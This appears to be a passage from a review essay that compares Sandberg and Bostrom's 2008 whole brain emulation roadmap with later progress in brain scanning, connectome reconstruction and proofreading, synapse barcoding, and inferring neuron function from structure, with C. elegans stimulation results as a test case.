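Every method so far requires a dead brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered scanning a living brain without harming it, and concluded that the prospects "do not look good at present". The scanner would have to image across more than 150 millimetres of head. It would also have to cope with movement, because each heartbeat shifts a cat's brain by 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres and the tissue holds still for as little as 5 to 20 milliseconds. It could not deposit harmful energy or disturb the mental state it was recording.

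They thought that only MRI could meet these conditions even in principle, but the movement of water molecules blurs anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres. Each doubling of the resolution also cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of eight, so going from 7.7 micrometres to the 50 nanometres of a thin axon would cut it by a factor of about 3.7 million. Better magnets can recover some of that loss, but they don't reduce the blurring.

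The verdict has held. Zanichelli and colleagues describe synapse mapping as inherently destructive. Light remains the best tool for watching neurons at work, but it scatters in tissue, so it can show individual cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Substances that make living tissue more transparent show some promise, but even with them, Zanichelli and colleagues consider it physically infeasible to image a whole mouse brain with light.

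Microscopes can now show living tissue in finer detail. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes an earlier method called LIONESS, which fills the spaces between living cells with dye so that the cells appear as shadows. A microscope that resolves details smaller than the diffraction limit images the tissue, and machine learning helps reconstruct the cells in three dimensions. The reconstructions are not accurate enough to show which neurons connect to which, and the method does not let microscopes see deeper into tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom's remaining suggestion was to place about a trillion nanomachines in or on the neurons, and nobody has built them.

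## Was turning images into wiring diagrams as tractable as expected?

A scan produces a stack of greyscale images, each showing thousands of tightly packed cell outlines. To turn them into a wiring diagram, people or software must trace each cell from image to image and find its synapses. In 2008 people did most of this by hand. Sandberg and Bostrom, citing a 2001 paper by Fiala and Harris, reported that this took 1 to 2 hours per cubic micrometre of tissue, which they called far too slow for even small volumes of cortex.

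A cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic micrometres, so tracing a cubic millimetre by hand at one to two hours per cubic micrometre would take 1 to 2 billion hours. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would need between 500,000 and a million years.

### What Sandberg and Bostrom expected

Sandberg and Bostrom expected software to take over the work of turning images into wiring diagrams. It would have to align the slices, remove noise, fill in lost data, trace membranes, find synapses and work out which cells connect. They foresaw few problems with the basic processing beyond the amount of data. They wrote that "basic contouring algorithms appear to work reasonably well" and thought someone could probably build a synapse detector. They thought image interpretation might delay the first emulations because it takes a lot of computing, but they did not expect this to last, since anyone able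 to run a large emulation would already have much faster computers.

Other parts of the roadmap are more cautious. Sandberg and Bostrom judged that interpreting images was already limiting research more than any shortage of them. They also listed automatic identification of synapses and connections among the technologies hardest to forecast, since few researchers worked on them and no large industry needed them. Still, one of their milestones was an automated pipeline that would turn a tissue sample into a simulation "without major human intervention".

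The tracing programs reviewed in the roadmap came largely from light microscopy and medical imaging. Some detected edges and linked them into outlines. Others reduced a cell to a thin skeleton along the middle of its branches, or followed a branch from a starting point. Many assumed that branches are smooth cylinders, but real dendrites have spines, and in an electron microscope image everything touches something else. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out this weakness and noted that a program trained on real data had proved more robust.

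### The amount of data

Data handling was a bottleneck in 2008. The roadmap relied on an estimate by John Fiala, who attended the 2007 workshop, that 0.1 mm³ of tissue would fill 73 terabytes after compression and a whole human brain would fill one zettabyte (a billion terabytes). He assumed pixels 2.5 nanometres wide, half the width of those in the roadmap's own scanning plan. At one byte per voxel, 0.1 mm³ would then fill 320 terabytes uncompressed, so he must have assumed a little more than fourfold compression.

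H01, one of the two cubic-millimetre campaigns, produced 1.4 petabytes for 1.05 mm³ of human cortex, which scales to about 1.9 zettabytes for a 1.4-litre human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a scan with 10-nanometre voxels and two bytes per voxel. The 2008 figure was therefore too low by a factor of two or three, though unlike these figures it allowed for compression.

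Compression has since improved far beyond what Fiala assumed. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2024 method that shrinks the images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction. If it works at scale, a human scan would take up 16 to 22 exabytes, about a fiftieth of the 2008 estimate. They calculate that scanning a human brain in a year would generate about 600 terabits a second, or about 5 after compression. Google has demonstrated data transfer at 13,000 terabits a second inside its data centres.

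To avoid storing every image, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that software could process each batch as it arrived, save the traced structures and delete the images. They conceded in a footnote that losing the images might matter, because a human scan would be expensive and hard to repeat. Zanichelli and colleagues think early projects will probably have to keep images detailed enough to show the vesicles and organelles inside cells, because nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs.

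### How software reconstructs the cells today

Laboratories differ in the details, but a modern pipeline works roughly like this:

1. Software stitches the overlapping pictures of each slice together and aligns every slice with its neighbours, correcting for stretching and small shifts.
2. A neural network decides which voxels belong to the same cell. It has learned to do this from small volumes that people coloured in by hand.
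3. The network's output consists of many small fragments, called supervoxels. Another program estimates which neighbouring fragments belong together and joins them into cells, a step called agglomeration.
4. A further network finds the synapses. It marks each one as a pair of points, one on the sending cell and one on the receiving cell, so that the software can look up which two cells are connected.
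5. People inspect the cells in a three-dimensional viewer and correct the errors. This is proofreading.

Misaligned slices are a dominant cause of errors in the later steps. Zanichelli and colleagues report that machine learning has reduced genuine misalignments to 0.06% of image pairs in some cases.

Most segmentation uses one of two kinds of network. In an affinity method, the network estimates how likely each voxel is to lie in the same cell as each of its neighbours, and a second program groups strongly linked voxels into fragments. Many such networks use a design called U-Net, which combines fine detail with a wider view of the surroundings. A flood-filling network starts from a single point inside a cell and selects nearby voxels to add at each step until it reaches membranes on all sides. It usually fills one cell at a time, which takes a lot of computing.

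*Structure and function of axo-axonic inhibition* shows the whole sequence on a modest scale. The team imaged a block of mouse visual cortex of about 250×140×90 micrometres, and used machine learning to align the images, segment them and detect synapses. Tracing this block by hand at the 2008 speed would have taken 3 to 6 million hours. The team still found proofreading necessary for precise measurements, and built an online system where people could edit how the software had joined the fragments.

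Software took over the tracing, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected, but the methods they surveyed contributed little. Jain and Lichtman write that early computational methods helped very little and that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, changed this. The trained program mentioned in the roadmap was a step toward deep learning. The roadmap was also too pessimistic about who would develop the technology. Deep learning developed outside neuroscience with heavy commercial investment, and Google's connectomics team now applies it to brain scans.

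The forecast about synapse detectors was right. Software found the hundreds of millions of synapses in the MICrONS volume. Automated detection also changed how researchers establish connections. In 2008 they commonly assumed that two neurons were connected wherever an axon passed close enough to a dendrite. That assumption gives reasonable statistics for a population but can be wrong about any particular pair.

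Another of the roadmap's suggestions is now used in a new form. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed that software replace lost image data with its most probable content, and even insert generic neurons into large gaps. International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) quotes Michal Januszewski of Google on the gaps between blocks of a fly's nervous system, which his team's collaborators had cut up. A generative model, a kind of neural network that produces new images, fills each gap so that the tissue looks continuous. This makes the later steps easier, but the filling is a guess, and a bad guess could lead the software from one axon into another.

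### Small error rates and long axons

Errors in tracing add up along the length of a fibre. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an axon 1 millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if each image covers 20 nanometres of depth. If the software makes one mistake in every 10,000 images on average, the chance that it traces the whole axon correctly is less than 1%. To succeed 99 times out of 100, it could make only about one mistake in every 5 million images.

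*ConnectomeBench* (2025) distinguishes split errors, in which the software breaks one neuron into separate pieces, from merge errors, in which it joins pieces of different neurons. A split loses connections, while a merge gives a neuron connections that belong to another cell. The more readily the agglomeration program joins fragments, the fewer splits it leaves, but the more cells it fuses by mistake.

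LICONN, a light-microscope method, uses flood-filling networks adopted from electron microscopy, so its results are one measure of how well those networks perform. In a test on mouse hippocampus, the software missed about 7% of the links but fused no axons or dendrites, so its errors were splits, which are easier to repair than mergers. A cubic millimetre is 12,000 times larger than the test volume, so even this low error rate would leave a very large number of splits to repair.

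Researchers have since tried to automate the repairs too. NEURD corrects merge errors using rules its developers based on the known shapes of neurons. RoboEM trains a network to steer along a fibre through the image stack while avoiding the membranes, and it has improved the segmentation of mammalian tissue. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a method that learns from human proofreaders' corrections. Its developers tested it during the proofreading of a real reconstruction, because a separate benchmark might not contain the same mix of errors, and they report improvements for invertebrate brains similar to those of RoboEM for mammals.

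The largest reported gain comes from PATHFINDER, a system that Januszewski and colleagues described in a 2025 preprint. It proposes many ways of assembling the fragments into neurons, then a second network, which looks at a larger region, judges whether each assembled neuron has a plausible shape. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this raised proofreading throughput 84-fold. The roadmap similarly suggested that recurring patterns in the brain could help software rule out wrong interpretations. However, the images came from a method that produces very good data, and Zanichelli and colleagues add that other groups have yet to confirm the result or show that it holds for other datasets.

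They also argue that AI will largely automate proofreading because it has already matched people at chess, Go and reading comprehension. Those successes are weak evidence about proofreading, and the measured gains on brain images are a better guide. Missing slices and other imaging defects cause many of the errors that people now have to fix, and a better program cannot recover detail that the microscope never recorded.

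### A whole fly brain

The first attempt to trace a nervous system by computer began long before the roadmap. Gerry Rubin, a senior group leader at Janelia, told reporters that when he arrived at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge in 1971, it had already bought a large computer to assemble the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*. After about two years the researchers realised that the computer was far too weak, and according to International Business Times Australia, they switched to photographic prints and coloured markers. Mapping the worm's roughly 300 neurons took a decade. Some forty years later, in 2021, researchers completed eight worm connectomes in two years, which Jain and Lichtman count as a fortyfold speedup.

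The adult fruit fly has far more neurons, and its brain became the first large test of automatic segmentation followed by complete proofreading. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes how the FlyWire project did this. The team took another group's public transmission electron microscope images of one female fly, realigned them, segmented all the neurons with software, and built a system that let many people proofread the same brain online.

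Fly laboratories around the world did much of the early proofreading, concentrating on the neurons they were studying. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge then proofread most of the remaining neurons, with help from volunteers. The finished map contains about 140,000 neurons and 130 million automatically detected synapses.

Automatic segmentation saved centuries of manual work on the fly brain. At the 2008 tracing speed, it would have taken 17.5 to 35 million hours, or 9,000 to 17,500 years of full-time work, to trace the fly's neuropil by hand. The neuropil is the part of the brain where branches meet and form synapses, and its volume is 0.0175 mm³. That estimate assumes the most laborious method, in which the tracer draws round every membrane. Before automatic segmentation was good enough, fly researchers worked faster by recording only the centre line of each branch. Zanichelli and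 colleagues cite an average of 11.2 hours per neuron for manual reconstruction in the fly. For 140,000 neurons, this comes to about 1.6 million hours, or nearly 800 years of full-time work.

FlyWire's success is also evidence against the plan to delete raw images after processing. Because the earlier group kept and published its images, another team could align and segment them again with better software.

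Proofreading was still necessary for the second adult fly, the male whose brain and nerve cord Google and Janelia mapped. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (2026) reports that the map covers more than 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types. Experts at Janelia checked and corrected the automatic reconstruction. The New Indian Express adds that the developers used these corrections to improve the software, so proofreading one part of the brain made the next part easier. IlSoftware.it's count of about 125 million synaptic connections is close to FlyWire's for the female brain. Press reports of 300 million may have counted different things, since one sending site in a fly often has several receiving partners.

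People still trace by hand where automatic methods don't suit the images. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* describes a compromise that saves both scanning and labour. The team images a large region coarsely and traces the main branches of its neurons by hand. They image only selected parts at synaptic resolution. Software segments the cells in those parts, and people proofread the result, using the hand-traced branches to help decide which pieces belong together.

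### The cubic millimetres of cortex

Only a small share of the neurons in MICrONS and H01, the two large volumes of mammalian cortex, has been proofread. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 proofreaders had fully corrected about 1,700 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in MICrONS, a little under 2%. In H01 they had corrected 104 of about 16,000 neurons, well under 1%.

Proofreaders had made 1,046,656 edits by 16 September 2024, according to the MICrONS Consortium. Some scientists corrected particular cells they needed for their studies, while other teams corrected the errors that did most damage to the overall connectivity, so some neurons are much more complete than others. The rest of the volume consists of automatic reconstructions, which are useful for studying the shapes of cells or their average connections, but an emulation of this piece of cortex would need the particular connections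 of every neuron.

The hardest structure to proofread is the axon of a pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, because it branches widely and becomes very thin. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading the part of one such axon near its cell body takes about 40 hours. If all 100,000 neurons in the MICrONS volume took as long, proofreading it would take 4 million hours, or 2,000 years of full-time work. That is about 15 seconds per cubic micrometre. Hand tracing in 2008 took some 230 to 460 times as much labour.

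Newer data and software should reduce this further. In a dataset of mouse hippocampus measuring 1×1×0.1 millimetres, proofreaders corrected axons about five times more efficiently than before, according to a personal communication that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. The table shows how long proofreading would take if this gain and PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain were separately applied to the full 40 hours, assuming 70 million neurons in a mouse brain and 80 billion in a human one.

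| Hours of human work | About 1 mm³ of mouse cortex | Whole mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tracing at the 2008 speed | 1–2 billion | 420–920 billion | 1,400–2,800 trillion |
| Proofreading, 40 hours per neuron | 4 million | 2.8 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Proofreading, five times faster | 0.8 million | 560 million | 640 billion |
| Proofreading, 84 times faster | 48,000 | 33 million | 38 billion |

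These figures are rough and could be too high or too low. Many neurons are smaller and simpler than a cortical pyramidal cell and would take less time, but the 40 hours cover only the local part of an axon, and some axons run the length of the brain or beyond. Even with the largest gain, a cubic millimetre would take a team of about two dozen people a year, and a human brain would take 19 million years of full-time work.

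The roadmap hardly considered the work of finding and repairing the errors that software makes in mapping the brain being copied. It does call for ways to validate the interpretation of scans, and for test cases in which researchers already know the right answer, but these would only show how accurate a program is. Sandberg and Bostrom saw interpretation mainly as a demand on computers, and expected faster computers to meet it. Faster computers did help, since deep learning depends on them. The remaining work is mostly human labor, which doesn't get cheaper with each generation of chips, so further progress has to come from software that makes fewer errors or corrects more of them itself.

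### Cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the full cost of reconstructing a neuron, including preparation, scanning, segmentation and proofreading, in 2025 dollars. Their best estimates are about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome and about $100 for recent larval zebrafish projects. This 165-fold fall somewhat overstates the improvement in methods, because the worm project's cost, about $5 million in total by this estimate, is spread over only 300 neurons, while a larger brain spreads its fixed costs over many more cells.

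A mammalian neuron still costs several times as much as a zebrafish one. The 40 hours of proofreading alone cost $400 per neuron if outsourced at $10 an hour, and a laboratory that buys the work as a service may pay $500 to $1,000. Mammalian neurons are larger than fly neurons and have more complicated shapes, so there is more of each cell to check and more places where the software can make mistakes. The experts Zanichelli and colleagues consulted expect the cost to fall below $100 soon, and repeating MICrONS with the hippocampus project's methods might bring it to about $80.

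One estimate, attributed to a 2023 report, puts the cost of proofreading a whole mouse brain at "upwards of $1 billion". That is about $14 for each of its 70 million neurons, far below the current price for a pyramidal cell. At $400 per neuron the total would be $28 billion, and at $80 it would be $5.6 billion. The lower figure is possible only if most neurons are much easier to proofread than pyramidal cells, or if software like PATHFINDER performs as well on other datasets as on its own. Proofreading a human brain at $80 per neuron would cost $6.4 trillion.

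Proofreading's share of the budget depends on the software assumed. The 2023 report put it at more than 95% of the total cost of an electron microscopy project. Zanichelli and colleagues also write that the latest methods reduce the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, which would make it affordable to reconstruct every neuron in a cubic millimetre. These statements can both be true only if the newest gains hold up in routine use, which nobody has yet shown on a complete volume of that size. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the published results don't support a reliable trend line, because projects differ in image quality, computing power and the type of neuron they trace. They would like laboratories to report errors and hours of work per cubic micrometre, the unit the roadmap used for its hand-tracing speed.

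### Labelling neurons so that they need less tracing

Tracing takes so much care because the only way to tell which neuron a distant piece of axon belongs to is to follow it back to the cell body without a single mistake. Protein barcoding would remove the need for this by giving each neuron its own combination of marker proteins in all its branches. Software could then match two pieces by their markers even when the tissue between them was damaged or missing.

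To barcode neurons, researchers use viruses to carry genes for several marker proteins into them. Each neuron takes up a different selection of the genes and makes the corresponding proteins. After the animal's death, researchers expand the brain tissue, then stain and photograph it in several rounds, a few markers at a time. The combination of markers present and absent at each spot forms the barcode.

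Brainbow, a 2007 technique, made neurons produce random mixtures of red, green and blue fluorescent proteins, which gave about 100 distinguishable colours. The proteins often spread unevenly through the cell, so the far end of an axon could have a different colour from its cell body. In 2020, Shen and colleagues combined Brainbow with expansion microscopy and repeated staining to image up to 15 targets in the same tissue.

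Barcodes can be useful even when neurons share them. With 25 markers, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, combinations, so in a brain with 80 billion neurons, about 2,400 neurons would share each one. Confusion is likely only where two neurons with the same barcode lie close together. A neuron with 4,000 synaptic partners has about one chance in 8,400 of sharing its barcode with at least one of them. This agrees with the estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues that about 10 million neurons in a human brain would have a synaptic partner with the same barcode. They consider this better than the error rates of current electron microscopy, and the position of a fragment would help to settle many of the doubtful cases.

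The calculation assumes that every neuron receives a barcode and that the microscope reads it correctly everywhere, but neither is close to true for a whole brain. Of the viruses Zanichelli and colleagues mention that can be injected into the bloodstream, the best reaches 5% to 20% of brain cells. The research organisation E11 Bio is developing barcoding for whole mammalian brains, and experiments have shown that software can match pieces of a neuron across gaps. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the approach unproven at scale, and want researchers to compare it with electron microscopy on the same kind of tissue to measure how many neurons and synapses it misses.

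Other groups label neurons with RNA barcodes and read the barcodes with sequencing machines. A single experiment can show which brain regions more than 100,000 neurons project to, but the method has mapped detailed connections for only hundreds of neurons, because it is hard to deliver the barcodes to the synapses and read them there.

Unlike tracing, using barcoding to emulate a person's brain would require delivering the viruses throughout the brain before death, because only living neurons can make the marker proteins.

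## Can a neuron's behaviour be read from a scan of its structure?

A corrected wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but a working model also has to reproduce what each connection does: whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell, how strongly, and for how long. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating these values from images "the hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting a scan. They wrote that researchers would need at least a tentative answer before anyone could judge whether emulation was viable as a research programme. They give the problem less weight in their closing discussion, where they mention the need for a research push on it but name computing power and money for scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold back large simulations.

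### What the wiring leaves out

The missing information depends on the type of model. A spiking model treats each neuron as a simple unit, while a compartment model also needs the electrical properties of each part of the cell. Between them they require:

- the sign of each synapse (excitatory or inhibitory), which depends on the chemical transmitter the sending cell releases and on the receptors of the receiving cell
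- the strength of each synapse
- its short-term behaviour, since many synapses weaken or strengthen temporarily when they are active several times in a row
- the rules by which its strength changes over minutes, hours and days, which a model needs if it is to learn
- the types of ion channel in each stretch of membrane and how many there are
- the effects of neuromodulators, substances that change how neurons respond to their other inputs

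The Neocortical Microcircuit Database, which Sandberg and Bostrom used as an example, described neurons with 234 measures of shape, 135 measures of electrical response and 51 genetic properties. An electron microscope scan supplies the measures of shape, but researchers have to get the electrical and genetic data from another source or infer them from shape.

One shortcut is to identify each neuron's type and give it that type's standard properties. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this would work for some cells, such as the five types in the cerebellar cortex. But they noted that neurons with the same shape don't necessarily behave alike, even though neurons with different shapes probably behave differently. Some studies of the well-studied pyramidal cells in the cortex's fifth layer had found a link between shape and firing pattern, and others had not. Gene activity looked more promising, because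 the activity of certain ion channel genes correlated strongly with measured currents. To use it, a scan would have to detect the messenger RNA in each cell, which electron microscopes cannot do.

### Different settings, same activity

Recording a neuron's activity does not necessarily reveal its properties either. Suppose a membrane has two kinds of open channel. Potassium channels pull the voltage towards −90 millivolts, and sodium channels pull it towards +60. The resting voltage is the average of the two, weighted by conductance (*g*), which measures how easily each ion passes:

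*V* = (−90 *g*ₖ + 60 *g*ₙₐ) / (*g*ₖ + *g*ₙₐ)

If the potassium and sodium conductances are 10 and 1, in arbitrary units, the resting voltage is about −76 millivolts. If they are 20 and 2, the voltage is the same, because only the ratio matters. Someone who only watched the two cells at rest could not tell them apart. But injecting a current *I* shifts the voltage by *I*/(*g*ₖ + *g*ₙₐ), so the second cell responds half as much as the first.

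Real neurons have many more kinds of channel, and most of them open and close as the voltage changes. Sandberg and Bostrom cited experiments by Achard and De Schutter, who fitted compartment models to recorded activity and found that different sets of conductances could produce the same behaviour. An emulation might therefore not need to get every conductance right, but each would still have to match the others closely, because the good settings formed thin, separate regions in the space of possible settings. A model that took half its conductances from one good setting and half from another could easily fail to reproduce the behaviour.

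The same problem arises in networks. If two neurons are always active together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, even with a connectome. They want researchers to stimulate chosen neurons and measure what happens to the rest, just as injecting a current distinguishes the two cells in the example.

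### Reading the transmitter from an image

In 2008 anatomists could identify a few broad classes of synapse in an electron micrograph. In the cortex, synapses with a thick layer of protein on the receiving side are mostly excitatory, and those with a thin layer appear to be inhibitory. The vesicles, small sacs that hold the transmitter, also differ. Small clear ones mostly hold small-molecule transmitters. Vesicles about 60 nanometres wide with dark cores appear to hold noradrenaline, dopamine or serotonin, and larger ones hold neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids. Sandberg and Bostrom saw no other feature of the vesicles that would identify the transmitter.

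Machine learning has since extracted more from such images, at least in the fruit fly. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024) started from 356 cell types whose transmitter other laboratories had identified with genetic or antibody methods. Those methods can take weeks per cell type and had covered only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 types in the central brain. The team found the same cells in two electron microscope datasets, one of a whole fly brain and one of the hemibrain. They cut out a cube of image, 640 nanometres on a side, around each site where a neuron releases transmitter. They trained a neural network to assign each cube to one of six transmitters and tested it on neurons left out of the training.

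On the whole-brain images, the network classified 87% of individual synapses correctly. When the team combined the predictions for all of a neuron's synapses by vote, the network classified 94% of neurons correctly. The figures for the hemibrain were 78% and 91%. Human experts cannot reliably make this distinction in invertebrates.

A network could score well just by recognising the brain region and guessing its most common transmitter, so Eckstein and colleagues repeated the test with some regions kept out of the training data, and again with some developmental families of neurons kept out. Accuracy remained high. The optic lobes, which process vision, provide a further check because the training data contained little from them. The network correctly labelled 96% of about 29,000 optic lobe neurons known to use acetylcholine, and 87% of about 3,600 known to use GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter.

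The remaining errors are clustered in particular neurons, though. If each synapse had an independent 13% chance of error, the vote would misclassify a neuron with 30 synapses about once in a million cases. In fact it misclassifies about 6% of neurons, or about 8,000 in a brain of 140,000. The network must therefore be making the same mistake for most of the synapses in each of these neurons, and voting cannot correct that.

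Some of these mistakes affect whole classes of cell. The network often assigned dopamine to Kenyon cells, which are central to the fly's memory and are known to use acetylcholine. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* replaced the predictions for some 1,600 Kenyon cells with the known transmitter. Serotonin was the least reliable category, with only 33% of known serotonin cell types correct in the whole brain and 38% in the hemibrain. Eckstein and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training examples.

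The method also assumes that each neuron releases a single small-molecule transmitter, and many of the clear errors involved cells suspected of releasing two. The assumption is false for some mammalian neurons. Starburst amacrine cells in the retina, for example, release both GABA and acetylcholine, which have opposite effects. The six categories also leave out the fly's roughly 53 neuropeptides and peptide hormones.

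Even a correctly identified transmitter does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving cell. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* notes that this also depends on the receiving cell's receptors, and that robust methods for detecting modulation by neuropeptides do not yet exist. Acetylcholine usually excites neurons, but one sensory neuron in the worm *C. elegans* has a receptor that responds to acetylcholine by letting in chloride, which inhibits the cell. When researchers stimulated a neuron that releases acetylcholine onto this sensory neuron, the sensory neuron's activity fell.

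Sandberg and Bostrom were right about what a person could see in a micrograph, but they underestimated how much information the images contain. The evidence against them comes from flies, whereas their remark about vesicles concerned mammalian cortex. In the cortex, the thickness of the protein layers at a synapse usually shows whether it is excitatory or inhibitory, so a model that needs only this sign would gain less from the new method there.

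### How strong is a synapse?

To measure a synapse's strength, a physiologist makes the sending neuron fire and records the voltage change in the receiving one. Repeating the stimulus also shows how the synapse adapts. Sandberg and Bostrom found mixed evidence that images could provide this information. Long-lasting strengthening probably changes a synapse's size, its curvature and the gaps in its protein layer, so its appearance should carry some information about its strength. But these changes vary with time after the strengthening, and a single image cannot show how long ago that was. They also noted that the geometry of neurons had not reliably predicted the strength of working connections.

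Sandberg and Bostrom's clearest counterexample was the silent synapse, which looks normal in an electron micrograph but lacks AMPA receptors, the membrane proteins that normally respond first when the transmitter glutamate arrives. It therefore has little or no immediate effect, though stimulation can make it active. They took this to suggest that electron micrographs cannot show function, and concluded that a scan might have to detect at least the AMPA receptors. They thought array tomography could probably do this.

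Later work on the worm has used synapse size as a stand-in for strength. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Cook and colleagues weighted each connection in their 2019 connectomes by the number of consecutive slices its synapses covered. That is a reasonable measure of how much contact two cells have, but it does not show how strongly one affects the other. Electron microscopy alone also cannot settle the doubt about silent synapses. Antibodies in expanded tissue could show whether the receptors are present, but researchers would still have to calibrate the stain's brightness against electrical recordings to convert it into a strength.

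How synapses change with learning is also hard to determine from a destructive scan, which captures each synapse only once. Two synapses that look identical and have the same strength may change differently in response to the same experience, and a single image would not show this difference unless it left a chemical or structural trace.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

*C. elegans* is the best animal for testing how much a connectome reveals, because researchers have known its wiring since 1986. Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested this directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms in which every neuron makes two proteins. One activates the neuron under a certain colour of light, and the other glows more brightly when the neuron's calcium rises, which is a sign of activity. Coloured markers let the team identify each neuron by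 name.

The team held each worm still but awake and used a laser to stimulate one neuron in its head for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while a microscope recorded the others. They stimulated another neuron every 30 seconds, mostly in random order, for up to 40 minutes. Across 113 worms, they recorded 186 of the 188 head neurons and measured 23,433 ordered pairs, 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, met the team's strict statistical test for a connection, which required that stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Of these effects, 11% were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because a fall in activity is visible only in a neuron that was already active. Many other pairs passed neither the test for a connection nor the separate test for the absence of one.

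These effects are not the same as synapses, because a signal can travel from one neuron to another through several others. In a simplified network where responses add up linearly, and *W* is the table of direct connection strengths, the total influence of each neuron on each other one is

*W* + *W*² + *W*³ + …

where *W*² covers routes with two steps, *W*³ routes with three, and so on. To make a fair comparison, Randi and colleagues therefore fed the worm's connectome into a more realistic model that follows signals along every route. They took the strengths from the wiring and the signs from gene activity, and stimulated each neuron in the model.

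The model got some things right. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, and directly wired neurons were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart. Overall, however, its predictions matched the measurements poorly. The R² was below 0, where 1 is a perfect match, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. A large share of neurons joined by a synapse had no detectable effect on each other, while some pairs with almost no predicted response had a large one.

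The team then let the strength and sign of every connection vary to fit the measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but remained poor. If the only problem had been that strengths and signs are hard to read from anatomy, fitting them should have removed most of the disagreement. Either the model's assumptions about how neurons respond were wrong, or signals were travelling by routes missing from the wiring diagram.

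### Signals outside the synapse

One such route is extrasynaptic signalling, or volume transmission. Neurons release neuropeptides and substances such as dopamine from dense-core vesicles, often away from synapses, and the molecules diffuse through the fluid between cells until they meet a matching receptor. To test for this, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that impairs release from these vesicles. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their responses agreed better with the wiring diagram.

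The clearest case was a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. Stimulating it activated three types of neuron that the anatomical model predicted would not respond. No synapse connects RID to any of them, but all three have receptors for peptides that RID produces. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

The team then searched the whole dataset for pairs that were connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in mutants. They found 53, about 4% of the functional connections, and consider this a lower bound because the search would miss pairs that communicate both by synapse and by diffusion. These signals were about as fast as the others, and some took less than a second.

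Sandberg and Bostrom had considered this possibility among thirteen complications that an emulation might have to include. They informally estimated how likely each was to be needed and how hard it would be to implement. The table compares four of those estimates with later evidence.

| Complication | Likelihood needed (2008) | Difficulty (2008) | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown transmitters and neuromodulators | very likely | minor | 461 matched peptide–receptor pairs in the worm, but most models still omit neuromodulation |
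| Volume transmission | somewhat likely | medium | fast signals in the worm that the wiring does not explain |
| Body chemistry, such as hormones | somewhat likely | medium | importance still unclear |
| Glial cells, which support neurons | possible | minor | importance still unclear |

For the worm, "somewhat likely" now looks too low. The case for including diffusion in an emulation is weaker for larger brains, because diffusion slows down sharply with distance. A molecule that takes one second to drift 20 micrometres needs about 100 seconds to drift 200. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a simulation in which dopamine from a single release was detectable up to 20 micrometres away. That is a large part of the worm's width of about 50 micrometres, but in a mammal's brain it covers only the immediate surroundings. Randi and colleagues suggest that peptides may be especially well suited to an animal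 as small as the worm. Mammals also have neuropeptides and receptors for them, including in the cortex, so emulating a mammal's brain may still require local diffusion, even if long-range diffusion is too slow to matter from moment to moment.

The roadmap's rating for neuromodulators was inconsistent with its own text even in 2008. The table rates the difficulty as minor, on the grounds that unknown modulators would resemble known ones. The accompanying text says that a model probably needs all modulatory interactions and that measuring them would be a "sizeable challenge". The text has proved more accurate, since sensors for observing these chemicals in living brains cover only a small fraction of the hundreds that exist, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

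Diffusing signals explain only part of the mismatch in the worm, since the mutants' responses still agreed poorly with the anatomical predictions. The experiment also has limits. The modified worms moved at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and their neurons may differ in other ways. Responses between the same two neurons varied from trial to trial and animal to animal, sometimes in sign. The wiring data came from other worms, and some synapses differ between genetically identical individuals. These limits make the data noisier than in an ideal test, but they do not explain strong responses like RID's, where there is hardly any wired route.

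Other groups can now test their own models against the measured map. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* does this with a simulation of a small group of neurons that control forward and backward movement. The paper compares the effects of stimulating each model neuron in turn with the responses measured by Randi and colleagues.

### Recording from living brains

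Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation required three main capabilities: scanning, translation into a model and simulation. Recording from living brains was not one of them. Their requirements did include "functional information", but by this they meant properties that a scanner could detect in preserved tissue. They rated it very unlikely that an emulation would need the brain's activity at the moment of scanning. People who wake from comas, or recover after cold has stopped their brain activity, remain themselves, so a copy would probably lose only its most recent memories.

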